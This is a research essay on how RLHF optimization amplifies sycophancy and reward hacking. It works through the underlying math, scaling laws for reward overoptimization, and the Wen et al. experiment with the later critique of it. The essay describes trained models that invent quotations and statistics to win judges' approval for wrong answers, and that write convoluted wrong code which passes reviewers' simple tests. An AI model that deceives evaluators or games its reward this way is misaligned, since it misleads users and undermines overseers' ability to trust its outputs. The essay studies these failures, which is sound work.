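The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the original ones. It is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. The number β is the optimization pressure, and a larger β makes it cheaper to move away. (Many papers use β for the strength of the penalty, which is the inverse.)

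The policy that maximizes this quantity has an exact formula:

new probability = old probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Only differences in reward matter, so the correct answer can have a reward of 0 and the wrong one 1. If β is 2, the wrong answer's weight is e², or about 7.39, and the correct answer's weight is 1. Multiplying by the starting shares gives 1.48 for the wrong answer and 0.80 for the correct one. The wrong answer's share therefore rises from 20% to 65%. If the judges had preferred the correct answer 73% of the time, the same training would have cut the wrong answer's share to about 3%.

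Training multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by the βth power of the judges' odds of choosing it. A slight preference for the wrong answer can therefore have a large effect if the optimization is strong enough. The table shows the wrong answer's share after training when it starts at 20%.

| Judges choose the wrong answer | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% of the time | 40% | 65% | 93% |
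| 56% of the time | 24% | 29% | 40% |
| 27% of the time | 8% | 3% | under 1% |

The middle row is about the size of the preference for agreement that Sharma and colleagues estimated.

Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this result:

change in the behaviour's share = Cov(behaviour, e^(β × reward)) / Z

The covariance (Cov) is taken over the starting model's answers. The behaviour becomes more common exactly when the covariance is positive, meaning that answers that show the behaviour have a higher average weight than those that don't. If the behaviour appears in a share *p* of the starting model's answers, the covariance equals *p*(1 − *p*) times the difference between the two average weights. In the example, that is 0.2 × 0.8 × 6.39, or 1.02. Dividing by Z, which is 2.28, gives the rise of 45 percentage points.

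The factor *p*(1 − *p*) means that optimization can only enlarge a behaviour the starting model already shows. Shapira and colleagues point out that the effect almost disappears when the starting model is confident of the right answer whatever the user believes. But enough optimization can make a rare behaviour common. With a reward gap of 1, a wrong answer that the starting model gives 1% of the time rises to 7% when β is 2 and 60% when β is 5.

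Without a penalty for leaving the starting model, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring answer, however narrow its lead. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves that a tiny change in reward can then switch the policy abruptly from one behaviour to another, and that adding a reward for randomness makes the change gradual again. The penalty has a similar effect. If the gap in the example moved from −0.01 to +0.01, the wrong answer's share would jump from 0% to 100% without a penalty, but rise only from 19.7% to 20.3% with β at 2. Xu suggests that such jumps explain why RLHF made models more misleading in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, but this is an interpretation of their results that Xu did not test further.

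### Average bias and exceptional answers

A real model can give many wrong answers and many right ones, with different rewards. When optimization is weak, the change in the behaviour's share depends only on average rewards. It is roughly β × *p*(1 − *p*) × the mean reward gap, which is the average reward of answers that show the behaviour minus the average reward of those that don't.

Shapira and colleagues trace this gap to the judges. They take pairs in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it, and average the log odds that judges choose the agreeing answer across these pairs. If the judges' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula and there are enough comparisons, this average, which measures the judges' bias, equals the mean reward gap. The direction of the bias then determines whether weak optimization makes the model more or less sycophantic.

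Agreeing answers can win more than half of comparisons even when the bias statistic is negative. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat the correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers win 54% of comparisons overall, but the statistic is about −0.09 because the absurd answer's heavy losses outweigh the others' narrow wins. Very weak optimization would therefore make agreement slightly less common. Stronger optimization soon gets rid of the absurd answers and favours the others, and at β = 1 agreement has risen from 20% to 25%.

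Human choices may not fit the Bradley–Terry formula, so Shapira and colleagues also prove a bound that allows for error. If the reward model's predicted probabilities are off by 5 percentage points on average, and all the true and predicted probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, the mean reward gap is at least the bias statistic minus 0.56. The bias in the 73% example exceeds 0.56, so the gap would still be positive. A preference of 56% is too weak for the bound to guarantee a positive gap, though the gap could still be positive because the bound is a worst case.

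The results of strong optimization depend much more on exceptional answers. Suppose every correct answer scores 1, while one in twenty wrong answers is very persuasive and scores 3, and the rest score 0. Correct answers score much higher on average, and at β = 1 the share of wrong answers falls from 20% to 15%. A developer who tested only this lightly optimized model would conclude that training was working. But the share of wrong answers rises to 42% at β = 2 and 83% at β = 3.

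An example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows why checking the reward model in advance might not help. Three outputs have true acceptability of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and rewards of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The worst output has the highest reward, but the starting model rarely produces it, so across its outputs, higher reward still goes with higher acceptability.

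### Choosing the best of several answers

Developers can also use a reward model without further training. In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N answers to a prompt, and the developers keep the one the reward model scores highest.

If the convincing wrong answer always scores higher than the correct one, best-of-N selects it whenever it appears among the N samples. When each sample has a 20% chance of being the wrong answer, the probability of this is 1 − 0.8^N, which is 59% for best of 4 and 97% for best of 16. If the wrong answer always scored lower, best of 4 would select it only when all four samples were wrong, about once in 600 attempts.

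The general formula resembles the one for training. Let *U* be the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. That answer wins if the other N − 1 all score lower, which has a probability of *U*^(N − 1). Shapira and colleagues show that:

change in the behaviour's share = N × Cov(behaviour, *U*^(N − 1))

Best of 16 depends only on which answer scores higher, not on the size of the gap. If judges chose the wrong answer 51% of the time, a reward model that accurately predicted their choices would still score it slightly higher, and best of 16 would pick it 97% of the time. Training with β = 2 would raise its share only to 21%.

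### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured the gap in three public reward models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. The prompts were factual questions in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the model's first answer ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"). For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user's view and 64 when told to be accurate and correct the user.

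Answers that agreed with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The proportion was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an answer. Corrections scored higher on most prompts, so optimization should make the model less sycophantic.

To test this, they split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to answers from a different model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. They used the same reward model to sort the prompts and pick the answers, so some agreement between the two steps was likely, but it was not guaranteed because the gap was measured on answers that another model had been instructed to write.

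They also found that a model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before. They report one rate for all prompts combined, so it doesn't show whether training had opposite effects on the two groups.

The figure of 30–40% is uncertain for other reasons. The instruction to support the user may also have produced warmer or more assertive answers, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or tone. In some of their prompts the user suggests the correct answer, and one example is a question about the model's favourite colour, so agreement is not a fault in those cases. Commercial developers often use larger, private reward models, which may behave differently. The theory also assumes unlimited comparisons and a policy that reaches the exact optimum, and real training achieves neither.

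Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. It subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the 73% example the penalty is 1, which cancels the gap and leaves the share at 20%. They did not test the correction in training, and it requires a reliable way to detect both agreement and false beliefs. A developer who could reliably detect false beliefs would need the judges less.

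### A test on robots

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the same exponential formula with full reinforcement learning. They trained simulated robots against Robometer, a reward model that scores a robot's performance from camera images and a written instruction. In one task, the robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and the error they studied was opening the upper drawer instead.

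| Change in share of attempts (percentage points) | Trained on Robometer | Trained on true task completion |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the correct drawer | +10.2 | +13.9 |
| Failed and opened the wrong drawer | +10.9 | +1.6 (could be chance) |

Robometer's score separated successes from failures well in general, but it barely distinguished opening the right drawer from opening the wrong one. Most failed attempts achieved very little and scored low. Opening the wrong drawer looked like progress, so training replaced some of the low-scoring attempts with successes and others with attempts that opened the wrong drawer.

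A behaviour can therefore become more common even when correct behaviour scores higher, as long as it outscores the behaviour it replaces. Suppose a model gives correct answers 10% of the time, convincing wrong ones 10% and obviously bad ones 80%, with rewards of 1.2, 1 and −1. At β = 1, the shares become 37%, 30% and 33%. The model is right much more often, but convincing answers have risen from one in nine of its wrong answers to almost half.

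In a second task, the robot had to stack a particular cube, with a decoy cube nearby. Before training, Luo and colleagues used only the starting policy's attempts to predict which of three arrangements would lead Robometer to reward stacking the decoy. In that arrangement, training raised the share of attempts that stacked the decoy from 20% to 69%, and in the other two it removed the error.

This is better evidence for the optimization step than the best-of-N test, because it includes real training, predictions made in advance and a comparison with a true reward. But it has no human judges, and a person who saw which drawer had opened would probably not make Robometer's mistake.

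### When the learned reward rises and quality falls

Researchers saw optimization go wrong long before they had this explanation. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts. Moderate optimization produced summaries that people preferred. With further optimization, the reward model's scores kept rising but people liked the summaries less, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries.

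Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this pattern systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of them to train smaller reward models, called proxies. They then optimized against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

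The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's score generally went on rising. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the gold score:

- **Best-of-N:** *d*(*a* − *b* × *d*)
- **Reinforcement learning:** *d*(*a* − *b* × log *d*)

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the proxy. Under the best-of-N formula, the score peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for N up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for N up to 60,000.

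Making the proxy larger or training it on more comparisons reduced the damage. A larger policy did not make it worse, at least for the two sizes the researchers tried. The KL penalty worked like stopping training early and did not achieve a higher gold score at the same KL distance, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. They attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those the proxy had learned from. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

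Later work has extended these results:

- **Other training methods:** *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train no separate reward model. GPT-4's preferences served as the gold measure.
- **More data:** Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. The best achievable gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number, so each further gain needed a much larger multiple of the data. Their gold measure was a 70-billion-parameter model, and they leave tests with human preferences to future work.
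- **Fresh feedback:** A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports that repeatedly retraining the reward model on new human judgments slows the decline, with smaller gains each time.
- **Other curves:** An imperfect reward does not have to produce a rise and then a fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes work by Khalaf and colleagues in which quality could also rise steadily, fall immediately, or fall and then recover.

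### Why falling quality does not show that people are fooled

In the experiment by Stiennon and colleagues, people noticed that the summaries had become worse, so the optimization had fooled only the reward model.

The gold model that Gao and colleagues used could also recognize the bad answers. Its scores defined quality in their experiment, so they could not be wrong. Gao and colleagues say their setup leaves out a separate problem, in which people choose outputs that only appear to be what they want. They give the simulated robot hand as an example.

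The curve looks different if people are fooled. In the 73% example, the reward model reproduces the judges' preferences without error, so a gold model trained on the same judges' choices would give the same scores. As the wrong answer's share rose from 20% to 65%, the average gold score would rise from 0.20 to 0.65, while correctness would fall from 80% to 35%.

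## The 2024 experiment on arguments for wrong answers, and the attempt to replicate it

Wen and colleagues collected about 150 hours of human judgments for their experiment, which they presented in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Half of the experiment used questions about long texts, and half used programming problems. On the text questions, the model gave about as many right answers after training on approval as before, but judges accepted far more of its wrong answers.

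Three researchers who later tried to build on the experiment found a serious problem in its code. During training, the code never gave the reward model the texts, and it usually gave the policy too little of them to work out the answers.

### Two trained models and 35 judges

The questions came from QuALITY, a public dataset of multiple-choice questions about stories and articles. The texts average about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and most people would need about 15 minutes to read one. For each question, three to five people had settled the correct answer without a time limit. Wen and colleagues kept two of the four options, the correct one and the wrong one with the most votes. The model had to choose one and write an argument for it. An answer counted as correct if the choice was right, even if the argument included an invented quotation.

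The researchers started with Llama-2-7B, a model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, and taught it to imitate 531 answers and arguments from an earlier study of debate. They then trained two versions of this starting model, each against a different reward model:

- **Task-specific:** This reward model learned from people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions. Khan and colleagues had collected the verdicts for another debate study, in which the judges had no time limit.
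- **General:** This reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons made by users of Chatbot Arena.

Wen and colleagues hired 45 freelancers to judge the results and first tested each of them on ten arguments. They dropped ten people whose accuracy was very low, particularly those who agreed with any argument the model produced. The remaining 35 were native English speakers, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. Because this screening removed the most credulous judges, the experiment may understate how often unscreened raters would accept a wrong answer.

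For each question, a judge saw the text, the two options and the model's answer with its argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was correct. A correct verdict earned $3 and any other verdict $1.50. No judge saw the same question twice or knew which model had written the argument. Judges gave their verdicts on a five-point confidence scale. Wen and colleagues counted an answer as approved only if the judge was at least 75% confident in it, so "I'm not sure" counted as disapproval.

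The researchers evaluated 250 questions for each comparison. On 200, the starting model and the trained model were both right or both wrong, in equal numbers. On the other 50, only one of them was right. They then weighted the results to match the proportions in the full set of questions. The false positive rate is based on the roughly 100 questions that both models got wrong.

### More approval, mostly for wrong answers

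Correctness barely changed with either reward model. The other measures all rose.

| | General reward model | Task-specific reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +9.4 | +6.0 |
| Judges' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| False positive rate | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% |

If correctness stayed exactly the same, we can also work out from these figures which answers gained the extra approval. Every error is either a wrong answer that judges approved or a right answer that they didn't. With the general reward model, approval rose by 9.4 points and errors by 7.4, so judges approved about eight more wrong answers and one more right answer per 100 answers. With the task-specific reward model, they approved about 11 more wrong answers and about five fewer right ones per 100. Clearer writing alone should have helped the right answers too, so it's a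 poor explanation of this result.

Even before the model was trained, the judges were wrong more than 40% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. That is understandable, since they had only three minutes for a text of that length. After the model was trained against the task-specific reward model, they were wrong more than half the time.

The starting model's false positive rate was 41.0% in one comparison and 46.7% in the other. Both comparisons used the same starting model, so the 5.7-point difference probably comes from the choice of questions and from chance. The increases of about 24 points are much larger. With 100 questions and one verdict on each, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 14 points.

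Wen and colleagues compared each judge's error rates for the two models to check whether a few unusually gullible judges had produced the average increase. The rate rose for 71% of judges with the task-specific reward model and 76% with the general one. In both cases, an average increase this large would occur about three times in 1,000 if training had made no difference (p = 0.003).

They also checked whether judges had put less effort into evaluating the trained model's answers, and found that judges used the full three minutes for both models. This is weak evidence of equal effort, because everyone reached the time limit, so time spent could not show a difference.

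Judges also became more likely to approve a wrong answer with 100% confidence. Wen and colleagues advise caution about the confidence ratings, partly because their payments discouraged judges from choosing "not sure". In the reading task, a correct verdict also earned the same $3 at 75% confidence as at 100%, so judges had no financial reason to admit a small doubt.

### Training on the right answers instead

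As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained the starting model with rewards based on true correctness in both the reading and programming tasks. In the reading task, the model earned a reward if and only if it chose the right option. Judges then evaluated its answers to a random 160 of the original 250 questions.

Correctness rose, and the false positive rate increased much less than it had after training on imitated approval. Wen and colleagues conclude that the flaws in the approval reward taught the model to exploit human weaknesses. The control does rule out the idea that reinforcement learning makes wrong answers convincing regardless of what it rewards.

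However, the two kinds of training differed in more than the accuracy of the reward. The reward for correctness depended only on the answer, so the model had no incentive to argue well, even for right answers. Wen and colleagues report that its arguments were generally unconvincing and led many judges to choose "not sure", which counted as disapproval. The low false positive rate may therefore come from poor arguments in general. A closer comparison would reward persuasive arguments only when they supported right answers. If the wrong answers of a model trained this way also became more convincing, the cause would be the reward for persuasion and not the judges' mistakes.

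### How the wrong arguments improved

Wen and colleagues compared the two models' arguments for the same wrong answers, along with the judges' comments. One question was about redirecting funds to open-access journals, which anyone can read without paying. The correct option was that this could improve publications overall, but both models chose the option that publishers would end up with more money.

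The starting model argued in general terms that open access lowers costs and leaves publishers with more to invest. The trained model presented what looked like long quotations from the text, with the names of two researchers, a reference to a 2006 study, and a claim that open access would add $1.7 billion a year to the British economy and $16 billion to the American one. Wen and colleagues describe this as fabricated statistical evidence. A judge agreed with the answer and gave the statistics in the article as a reason. Even if the figures had been genuine, they would not have supported the answer, because they were about whole economies rather than publishers' income.

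The starting model also invented evidence, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant, and judges noticed. Training made the evidence appear to fit the argument. Sometimes the evidence was real but selective, which is harder to catch because a judge who looks up the quotation will find it in the text.

The trained model was also more consistent. It usually kept to its choice, while the starting model sometimes began by defending one option and finished by supporting the other. One judge complained that the starting model had argued for both.

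Other arguments contained reasoning errors that were easy to miss. One question asked how hybrid open-access journals differ from full ones, and the wrong option was that hybrids use "green" practices and full journals use "gold". The trained model argued that hybrid journals must be green because authors can pay to make their articles open, then gave the same reason for why full journals must be gold. A judge found the logic reasonable and approved the answer with 75% confidence, but remarked that green and gold needed definitions.

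These cases show what judges accepted, but the researchers selected them by hand and did not count how often each kind of argument appeared. The cases also don't explain why the model invented evidence about a text it was supposed to have read.

### The text that was missing during training

The critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026), appeared in December 2025 on the forum LessWrong and then in the blog track of ICLR 2026. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll write that they had planned to extend the experiment to feedback from AI models. They reran the original code with the general reward model and reproduced the part that needed no human judges, where reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly.

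They then noticed that their trained models gave the same letter in about 98% of answers, always A in some runs and always B in others. The starting model supplied with the original code already answered B 88.5% of the time, which its developers had not known. If the correct answers are split evenly between A and B, a model that always chooses the same letter is right about half the time. Accuracy in the original experiment was about 52% before training and 50% after, so the model may never have meaningfully chosen between the answers.

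A possible explanation is in the code, which cut each text to about its first 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of an average text, before passing it to the policy. Some shortening was unavoidable, because Llama 2 can take in only 4,096 tokens and many of the texts are longer. But the code kept less than an eighth of that limit.

Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to check whether the shortened texts still contained enough information to answer the questions. It classified 88.6% of the texts in the training set and 86.4% of those in the validation set as insufficient. These are an AI model's estimates, but GPT-4o seems to have been able to interpret the material, since it answered at least 92% of the questions correctly when given the full text.

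At those rates, a policy that answered every answerable question correctly and guessed the rest would score only about 56% or 57%, or a little more if the wording of the options gave some answers away. Even a perfect reward could not have raised accuracy beyond that.

The reward was not good either, because both reward models received the question, the options, the policy's choice and its argument, but no part of the text. They could penalize an argument that contradicted itself, but they could not tell a real quotation from an invented one or check whether a real quotation answered the question. The task-specific reward model also lacked the text while it was being trained on people's verdicts.

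Most of each text was missing, so the policy usually couldn't find the right answer, and correctness had almost no chance to rise. Finding the right answer would also have earned little extra reward, but training could still improve the arguments. Yet Wen and colleagues had presented flat correctness alongside rising approval as a sign that RLHF improves appearances instead of performance.

Chandna and colleagues say that the original paper mentions neither the shortening of the texts nor the reward model's lack of access to them. They are right about the shortening. An appendix table does list the reward model's inputs, and the text isn't among them. But the table also leaves the text out of the policy's inputs, although the policy did receive the beginning of it, so a reader could easily assume that both models received the text and the table just didn't list it. Nothing in the main account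 of the experiment corrects that impression, and the reward model's lack of access is important enough that it should have been mentioned there.

### What happened with the full text

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with three changes:

- **Text:** The policy and the reward model both received the full text.
- **Model:** Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters and room for 128,000 tokens, replaced Llama 2.
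- **Prompts:** The policy reasoned before choosing an answer, instead of choosing first and then defending its choice. The reward model received new instructions based on those in the study by Khan and colleagues.

Besides supplying the missing text, the retest used new instructions that directly discouraged inventing quotations, one of the main ways the original model had misled people. The instructions described a system that would mark each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly and as unverified otherwise. The reward model was told not to trust unverified quotations, and the policy was told that it would lose points for them.

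With all three changes, reward and accuracy rose together. The researchers also tried the new model and prompts without the full text, so the policy again received only the beginning of the text and the reward model received none of it.

| Training run | Accuracy | Did reward rise while accuracy fell? |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | about 52% → 50% | Yes |
| Full text, new model, new prompts | 49% → 72% | No |
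| Shortened text, new model, new prompts | close to chance | No |

Chandna and colleagues also say that accuracy in the successful run rose from 36% to 70% during training, and they do not reconcile this with the increase from 49% to 72%. A score of 36% is worse than guessing, which suggests that some answers were marked wrong because they contained no choice. Early in training, the model sometimes ran out of space before it finished reasoning, so part of the rise from 36% probably came from learning to finish its answers. Only the rise from chance to about 70% shows the model learning to choose the right option.

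This is strong evidence that the original experiment prevented an improvement that approval training could otherwise produce. The comparison between the last two rows of the table is especially informative because the model and prompts were the same and only access to the text changed.

The last row is harder for the critics to explain. If omitting the text had been enough to cause reward hacking, removing it again should have brought the reward hacking back, but it didn't. Chandna and colleagues still write in their summary that the reward hacking was entirely due to the missing text, which is a stronger claim than their results support. The change of model or the change of prompts must also have made a difference, but they did not test the two separately. Each run needed eight A100 processors for about three days, and they had a small academic budget.

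They argue that a further test would not rescue the original result. If the newer model removed the reward hacking, the effect may not transfer between models. If the prompts removed it, the effect may disappear when the setup is made slightly more realistic. Either explanation would make the original finding less general without showing that it was false for the model Wen and colleagues trained.

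The answer in the last row also depends on a narrow definition of reward hacking. Chandna and colleagues say there was none because accuracy did not fall while reward rose, but accuracy started near chance and had little room to fall. They also say reward increased over training in the runs they plotted. If this run was one of them, the policy earned more reward without getting noticeably more answers right, which is close to the pattern Wen and colleagues originally described.

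Such a pattern can also have causes other than missing information. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model against a weaker AI judge that saw each maths question in full, and the model's reward still rose while its accuracy fell.

### Did anyone intend the model to mislead?

Much of the dispute is about the word "unintended". Wen and colleagues use "intended sophistry" for experiments in which researchers deliberately induce misleading behaviour through a prompt, the training examples or the reward. Their examples include a human test in which Sharma and colleagues told a model to deceive people, a model that Hubinger and colleagues trained to write vulnerable code when a trigger appeared in the prompt, and experiments in which Denison and colleagues used rewards designed for a model to exploit.

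Wen and colleagues called their case "unintended sophistry" because they had used what they described as a standard RLHF pipeline. To support the distinction from deliberate corruption, they tested a detector on the programming task. The detector worked on the deliberately corrupted model but did little better than guessing on theirs.

Chandna and colleagues think the missing text makes the experiment closer to the intended kind. A developer who hides the evidence from both the policy and the reward model creates conditions that favour persuasion over accuracy, even without meaning to. They consider these conditions major bugs that a company would try to avoid.

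The LessWrong version of the critique (2025) includes a reply from the original team. They said the flaws in the reward were deliberate, because the experiment was a "model organism", a model built to show a problem so that researchers can study it. They said they did not intend the model to deceive human judges, and had not asked for deception in a prompt, trained the model on examples of it or written a reward for it. They argued that any reward learned from human preferences can be exploited, and that using one should not count as intending the result.

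They also defended the setup as realistic, because people with limited time can't check a long text for every answer, and a reward model without the text represents such people. Earlier debate studies had likewise used judges who could not read the whole text. On the shortened texts, they pointed out that popular training software often truncates inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may face the same problem. They accepted that intention is a matter of degree and that people may reasonably disagree about where to draw the line.

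The reply is persuasive about whether the outcome was intended. If every exploitable reward made the outcome intended, almost no misbehaviour learned through RLHF would count as unintended, and the distinction would be useless. The model's arguments for wrong answers also had to persuade human judges, who had information that the reward model lacked.

The defence of the reward model's limited view is weaker. The model had less information than either group of people it was meant to represent, although hurried raters do skip source material and some professional raters have only a few minutes for each task. The judges in this experiment had the text and three minutes to search it. The people whose verdicts trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit, and according to Chandna and colleagues they had other help, including a tool that verified quotations.

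The defence of the shortened input is even weaker. A judge's lack of time doesn't justify withholding text from the model that has to answer the question. A developer who wanted correct answers about long documents would have to fix the truncation, common as it may be in training software, because no reward could teach the policy to find information it never received. Llama 3.1, which could have read every text in full, came out a couple of months before the original paper.

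The original paper claimed that a model learned to mislead people although nobody asked it to, and that standard RLHF leads to this result. The reading task supports only the first claim, which the reply defends successfully. The second needs evidence from a setup in which the policy could have learned to be right instead.

### The part that nobody has repeated

Chandna and colleagues retested one of the experiment's three settings. They did not retrain a policy against the task-specific reward model, although they see no reason why it would escape the same problems. They also did not repeat the training on the programming task, where their objections are milder. They ran no human study, so their results cover the policy's accuracy and reward but not the original paper's most important result, that people accepted more of the policy's wrong answers.

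That result holds despite the missing text, because the judges had the whole text and could have caught an invented quotation that the reward model could not check. They accepted 65–70% of the trained model's wrong answers, compared with 41–47% before training. Chandna and colleagues point out that a policy would ordinarily have to exploit the reward model before it could exploit people in the same way. The original policy did exploit the reward model, and the human judgments show that what it learned also worked on people. It could easily have failed to, since a policy trained against a reward model that had so little information might have produced arguments that any reader with the text would reject.

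We don't yet know whether wrong answers also become more convincing when the policy can learn to give right ones. An increase in accuracy doesn't settle this, because about 28% of the answers in the successful retest were still wrong, and no judge has evaluated them. They might be misreadings that are easy to spot, or they might be the mistakes the model argued for most persuasively, since a reward model would be least likely to penalize those.

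The retested model gave 51 wrong answers per 100 before training and 28 after. If judges accepted those answers at the rates Wen and colleagues measured for the general reward model, 46.7% before training and 70.2% after, they would accept about 24 wrong answers before training and 20 after. A user would miss slightly fewer errors, but each remaining error would be much harder to recognize.

Chandna and colleagues agree that optimizing for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead. They say this is clearly true in theory and has happened in real products, though there the feedback came from users rather than paid annotators. They object that the original experiment reveals little about how strong the effect is in ordinary training with annotators, and probably exaggerates it. Neither team has run the human study needed to measure the effect, which would test a policy that had access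 to the full text and was trained against a reward model that had learned from judges with the text and a time limit.

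## Code that passes the checks a reviewer runs

In the programming half of their experiment, Wen and colleagues trained a model on a reward that imitated the quick tests reviewers run on code. The model received most of the problems in full, so it had a much better chance of learning to be right than the model in the reading half. But the share of correct programs barely rose, and reviewers accepted many more of the wrong ones.

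### A reward built from reviewers' habits

The problems came from APPS, a public collection of difficult programming exercises. Each has a written description, a reference solution and a set of unit tests (34 on average), which run a program on a chosen input and compare its output with the correct output. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

Wen and colleagues started with Deepseek-Coder-7B, a code-writing model with 7 billion parameters, and first taught it to imitate the reference solutions. They did not have enough human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they ran a pilot study to see how reviewers worked. The reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. The researchers therefore rewarded any program that passed the two simplest APPS tests for its problem, meaning the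 two that the starting model's own programs passed most often.

This reward was a stand-in for human approval. Wen and colleagues found that its correlation with their reviewers' verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between two reviewers (0.63). The full set of tests correlated less strongly with the reviewers' verdicts (0.49).

However, neither test could measure how the code looked. A reward model trained on real verdicts might have learned to favour clear code, or code that only looks professional, but we can't tell which from this experiment.

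A program that passed only the two simplest tests earned the same reward as one that passed all 34. Suppose a program has to find the largest number in a list and starts by assuming that the answer is at least zero. It gives the right answer for 3, 8 and 5 but the wrong one for a list of negative numbers. If both reward tests use positive numbers, training gives the model no incentive to correct the mistake. A reviewer who tries only two short lists of positive numbers won't find it either.

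### What the reviewers accepted

The reviewers were ten college students with Python experience, most of them studying computer science or electronic engineering. Wen and colleagues had hired 20 and dropped those who wrote careless tests or cheated, for instance by submitting verdicts that read like ChatGPT's. Reviewers had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own inputs.

After training, reviewers' approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points. Their overall error rate rose by almost the same amount, from 31.3% to 45.7%, and their false positive rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. If the share of correct programs stayed the same, reviewers approved about 14 more wrong programs per 100 reviewed and no more correct ones.

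The error rate rose for nine of the ten reviewers. With so few people, the statistical evidence is weaker than in the reading half. If training had made no difference, an average increase this large would occur about one time in 20 (p = 0.049).

Lack of effort is a poor explanation for the errors reviewers missed. They spent an average of 558 seconds on the trained model's programs and 540 on the starting model's, and they wrote slightly more tests, with more variety, for the trained model's. These figures are better evidence of effort than those from the reading half, where everyone used all the available time.

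The reviewers had some doubts, giving most of the additional wrong approvals with 75% confidence rather than 100%, even though the payments strongly favoured claiming certainty. A correct verdict earned $9 at 100% confidence and $4 at 75%, while a wrong one earned $1 at 100% and $2 at 75%. A reviewer who thought a program was 60% likely to be right could therefore expect $5.80 from claiming certainty and $3.20 from choosing 75%. Wen and colleagues suggest that the reviewers knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs.

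In the control run, where the model had to pass all the tests to earn its reward, correctness rose and the false positive rate increased much less. This control is more informative than the one in the reading half because the rewards in the control and main runs both came from running tests and differed mainly in how many tests a program had to pass.

### How the wrong programs got through

In the paper's main example, both models wrote a wrong program for the same problem. The starting model put the central decision in a short helper function called "check", and the reviewer could find the mistake by reading it. The trained model's program had no helper functions, only nested loops and conditions that were hard to follow. The reviewer wrote tests instead, and the program passed all of them.

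The program the reviewer approved passed 26.8% of the APPS tests, while the starting model's program passed 58.3%.

According to Wen and colleagues, the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a reviewer wrote, while the trained model's could pass all three to five of the reviewer's tests, which the model had never seen. Wen and colleagues suggest the model may have learned to predict the tests. A simpler explanation that also fits is that simple tests of the same problem resemble one another, so training a model to pass two of them will help it pass others.

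Passing more simple tests can be a real improvement, even if the program is still wrong. The paper gives the results on the full tests for four pairs of wrong programs:

| Starting model's program: APPS tests passed | Trained model's program: APPS tests passed | Reviewer's own tests passed by the trained model's program |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26.8% | 4 of 4 |
| 34.2% | 44.7% | 3 of 3 |
| 58.1% | 32.6% | 3 of 3 |
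| 58.3% | 26.8% | All |

The trained model's program was closer to correct in two of the four pairs and further from correct in the other two. The researchers picked these pairs as illustrations, so the split doesn't show which outcome was more common, but it does show that a reviewer could be more impressed by a program that worked less often.

Wen and colleagues also measured the readability of the incorrect programs. Those from the trained model had fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity, which counts the separate paths through a program. A program with more paths is harder to understand, and a few tests are less likely to cover them all.

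The trained model was also less likely to make the errors that reviewers look for first. In one problem, people queue to buy cinema tickets that cost 25 rubles. Each person has a 25, 50 or 100 ruble bill, and the program has to decide whether the clerk can always give change. The starting model's program looked at the two previous customers without checking that there were two, and a reviewer noticed this immediately. (Wen and colleagues say that the program would crash. In Python, a negative position counts from the end of the list, so the program would instead look at people at the back of the queue, which is also wrong.) The trained model's program was still wrong, but it avoided this mistake and passed all five of the reviewer's tests.

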